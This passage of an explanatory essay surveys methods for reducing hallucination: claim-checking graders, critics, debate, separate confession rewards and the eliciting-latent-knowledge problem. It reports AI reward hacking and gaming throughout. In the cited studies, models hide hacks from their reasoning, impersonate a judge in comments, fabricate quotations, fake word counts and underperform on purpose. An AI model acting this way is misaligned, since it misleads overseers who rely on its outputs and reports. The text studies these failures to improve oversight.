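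Another danger is that grading the reasoning changes what a model writes more than what it does. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which the training pressure reached the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run concerned shortcuts, not factual claims, but a reward for reasoning without visible errors could have a similar effect.

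### A grader with a library

A reward that checks each claim is a form of approval, given by an automated grader with access to sources. It should catch more errors than a human rater with three minutes and no internet access, but it still depends on which errors the grader detects and what its sources contain.

A true claim can be unsupported if the evidence doesn't cover it. If the library's article on Kalai doesn't mention the dissertation, the real title and the one R1 invented both count as unsupported, and the model earns the most reward by leaving the title out. That prevents a hallucination, but it also discourages the model from giving the title even when it would get it right. FSPO partly avoids this problem by giving 0 to a statement that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, whereas precision and FaithRL treat it like a contradicted one. However, if an answer with an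 invented title succeeded, FSPO would reinforce the title along with the rest of the answer.

The experiments provide little evidence about obscure subjects, because researchers need sources to train on. Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, and Ren and colleagues discarded questions that they couldn't match to an article. Such training might teach a model to be careful in general, or only to repeat what Wikipedia covers. To find out which, researchers would need to test the model on facts that are missing from those sources.

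A reward can use the model's own confidence instead of a reference library. In a second version of their method, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, asked a model the question 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of replies that gave the most common answer. Unsupported claims in the Llama 2 biographies fell from 5.2 to 2.1, but supported claims fell slightly too, from 12.2 to 11.3. Confidence is a useful guide when the model's errors vary, but a falsehood it repeats every time gets the highest score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, instead reward steps whose internal activity suggests deep reasoning. They report fewer hallucinations, though deep reasoning from a false premise can still reach a false conclusion.

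A grader makes mistakes even when it has the right source. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, asked models to mark the exact stretches of text that a source didn't support, and compared the results with human annotations. GPT-5 found 71% of the text that the annotators had marked, but they hadn't marked 70% of the text it flagged. For o3, the figures were 63% and 57%. Judging a whole claim is easier than finding exact boundaries, so a claim-checking reward probably has lower error rates than these.

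Training the grader by reinforcement learning helps, but it can also bias the grader toward reporting no errors. A 7-billion-parameter model that Su and colleagues trained for this task did better overall than either OpenAI model. With plain GRPO, however, it increasingly reported no unsupported text, because an empty list was an easy way to earn the full reward on passages that contained none. The researchers had to halve the training signal from those passages to correct this. A grader with the same bias would let many false claims pass if it supplied the reward for another model.

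The choice of grader also affects the results. Wang and colleagues got worse results with a version of Google's Gemini Flash as the grader than with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter. They did not systematically study how accurate a grader has to be.

Checking every claim takes far more computing than comparing an answer with an answer key. Chen and colleagues started with a checker that took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but grading occupied 32 high-end graphics processors, compared with 40 for the training itself. A small grader can need much less computing. FaithRL used fewer processor hours than plain GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B because the model learned to write much shorter answers.

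Most of these trials also measure success with a claim checker, so a habit that earns undeserved reward in training may also inflate the final score. Chen and colleagues used different models as graders in training and testing, and Wang and colleagues did so on two of their three long-answer tests. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it if both graders share a weakness. Human checks, like those by Tian and colleagues, are the best safeguard. Chen and colleagues skipped them because of the cost, which they put at about $4 per answer.

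## Trials of better judging: assisted raters, debate and a separate reward for confessing

An answer-match reward needs an answer key, and a claim checker needs sources. For many requests developers have neither, so training depends on a person or another model judging the answer. Unaided judges miss many errors, so researchers have tried giving them help. They have also trained models to report faults in their own answers.

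### Critics that look for errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise other models' answers, mainly computer code. The critic, CriticGPT, quotes part of an answer and explains what is wrong with it.

Raters can struggle to tell whether such a criticism is correct. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train the critic with ordinary RLHF. The reward was still based on approval, but the raters knew about at least one real error in the code. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

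CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on each example, so lack of time can't fully explain why people miss errors. McAleese and colleagues say that the reviewers sometimes didn't know the programming libraries involved.

In another test, closer to the problem of hallucination, the critic reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Selection may explain part of this difference, because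 the answers that the critic flagged were probably worse than average.

Critics also invent bugs much more often than human reviewers do. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. Contractors who edited the critic's comments included fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, but more than people working without it.

In the earlier approval example, raters approved every right answer and caught 30% of wrong ones, so a right answer earned 0.3 points more than a wrong one on average. Suppose a critic raises the share of errors caught to 60%, but its invented faults lead raters to reject 10% of right answers. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so the advantage of being right grows to 0.5. If raters instead rejected 40% of right answers, the advantage would shrink to 0.2, which is less than it was without the critic.

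McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on ratings made with the critic's help, so they couldn't show that such an assistant would hallucinate less. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

### Debate before a judge who lacks the facts

A critique gives the judge one more opinion to assess. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and can attack each other's arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. After three rounds, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was right.

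For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Greater persuasiveness made the model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the other. This matters because approval rewards also make models more persuasive.

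The result depends heavily on a program that checked the debaters' quotations from the story and marked those that matched the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They add that knowledge stored in a model's parameters may be hard to cite or verify. Two models debating the title of Kalai's dissertation from memory would have no text to quote, and both titles might be false.

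*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and non-experts chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The published percentages are consistent with a debate group of only about 90 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Combining several judges' weighted votes gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

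Model judges in the same study improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. However, model judges were more accurate than people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used factual claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, compared with 78.5% for models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

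*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments on code and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

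Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a judge can't gain much from a critic who knows no more than the judge does.

### Training against a critic

These experiments measure how well judges do, but training is a harder test because the model has thousands of chances to find answers they wrongly accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

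Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did something of this kind in about 90% of its solutions. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic as well. If a solution earned 0.75, its critic earned 0.25. The judge now stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak:

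| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. The second result is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but gave it no reward for doing so, and late in training it rarely did. When they weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought, the critic routinely fabricated quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again. In mathematics, a judge can compare a quotation with the solution or redo a step. Kenton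 and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on questions without such checks.

### A separate reward for confessing

The model that wrote an answer may have information that outside critics and debaters lack, such as whether it ran a program or had a source for a link. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to disclose this information in a second output, called a "confession".

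In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers and then receives a system message with instructions to write a report. The report lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions. A separate reward model scores only the report's honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure.

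Four of the researchers explain why this should favour honesty in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more on average. If denying the cheating fools the confession's grader half the time, admitting it earns more as long as that grader accepts true admissions more than half the time. This is likely because the model can point to exactly what it did. The table assumes the grader accepts 90% of true admissions, and it adds the expected rewards for the answer and the confession.

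| After cheating | Separate rewards | If admitting it cancelled the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Deny it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

When the confession is rewarded separately from the answer, a model that cheated gets more reward by admitting it than by denying it, which would not be true if an admission cancelled the answer's reward. But the model also keeps its reward for cheating, so confessions reveal bad answers without making them less likely. Separate rewards don't fully isolate the answers from confession training either. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that the same parameters produce both outputs, so training one could in theory change the other.

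OpenAI tested the reasoning with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words. It learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words, and the grader increasingly accepted this. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Even a poor grader could confirm that a count was wrong once a confession pointed it out.

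### How often the model owned up

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour that it failed to report must be higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives separate figures for five tests of hallucination:

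| | Confessed to hallucinating | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published shares, which add up to 95.3%, imply that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in about a fifth of the answers that contained none. Discarding every answer with a confession would therefore lose some good answers, but far fewer than discarding the same number at random.

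These are very good results for a method that doesn't need an answer key, but they come from tests meant to cause failures. The model also did worse on some other kinds of misbehaviour, and in one of the study's 12 tests it confessed less than half the time.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed instead of saying it was unsure. The opposite happened in one test, of deliberately poor performance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

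According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't recognised. Unrecognised mistakes seriously limit how much hallucination confessions can reveal, because a model that has stored a false date as a fact won't report it as an error. The 93% suggests that the model usually had some sign that its answer was unreliable. It may also have learned to confess whenever a question looked hard, which would explain some of the false confessions.

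Other models make false confessions without this training, so admissions need checking too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, although nobody had trained it to invent them. Two Qwen models each did so on 1 of 40.

Confessions can supplement the chain-of-thought monitoring described earlier. They still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they may remain useful if future models reason less legibly. However, Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly confess what the report asks about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. When they gave a monitor the confession as well as the chain of thought, or instead of it, the monitor did better on some tests and worse on many others.

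### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

Every method so far rewards statements that a judge accepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, explains why this may not teach a model to report what it knows, even if the judge never makes a mistake in training.

In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could take the diamond and make the camera show a fake picture. An AI that predicts this picture correctly must in some sense represent the tampering, so researchers would like to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for simple cases, in which people can tell what happened.

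Two ways of answering would fit those examples. A "direct translator" puts the AI's own picture of events into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. In the simple cases both give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the training data doesn't favour honesty. When the tampering is invisible, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

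Mistakes by the judge make this worse. If people label 100 cases and get 95 right, a translator that always reports the truth matches 95 of the labels, while a perfect simulator of their judgments matches all 100. Training then favours the model that repeats people's errors.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels. One is to have a person tamper with the vault and then say what really happened, much as OpenAI's contractors knew where they had put the bugs. Another is to use AI assistants, including debaters, to help people understand more. Each would expose a model that simulates the original, less informed person. But training could then produce a simulator of the better-informed person, which would give fewer wrong answers but would still be wrong about anything that person couldn't discover.

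Rewarding an outward sign of honesty isn't enough either. One proposal was to reward answers that change when the AI's internal state changes, since a human simulator's answers would depend only on the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A model could use its internal state to choose at random among the stories a viewer would find possible, so its answers would vary without being any more honest.

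This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that can't fail, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a model that reports what it knows or one that simulates a person, and that reporting may often be simpler for the model.

Experiments show models drifting towards what a judge accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics. The judge was a larger model that couldn't see the right answers. In one version, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge was harder to fool, and the share it accepted rose from 47% to 58% while accuracy stayed at 33%.

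The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In an example from a slightly larger model, every step was right until the end, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Training can produce such answers just by reinforcing the kinds of mistake that the judge already overlooks, without the model having to simulate the judge.

### Which hallucinations these methods can reach

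Critics and debaters are most useful when the judge can confirm an error after someone points it out, such as a wrong sum, a misquoted passage or a claim that contradicts a document. They could also help with an invented reference, if the judge can search for it. Confessions are better suited to facts about the model's own work, which an outsider may be unable to check. Examples include o3's claim to have tested a prime number with a program and o1-preview's plausible but invented links.

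The false title of Kalai's dissertation is harder to catch, because a critic that can't look up the dissertation can't tell the false title from the real one. If DeepSeek-R1 internally represented its title as true, a confession would repeat the error. The confession could still disclose that the title came from memory and that the model had checked no source. That disclosure would be true and would warn any user who saw it.
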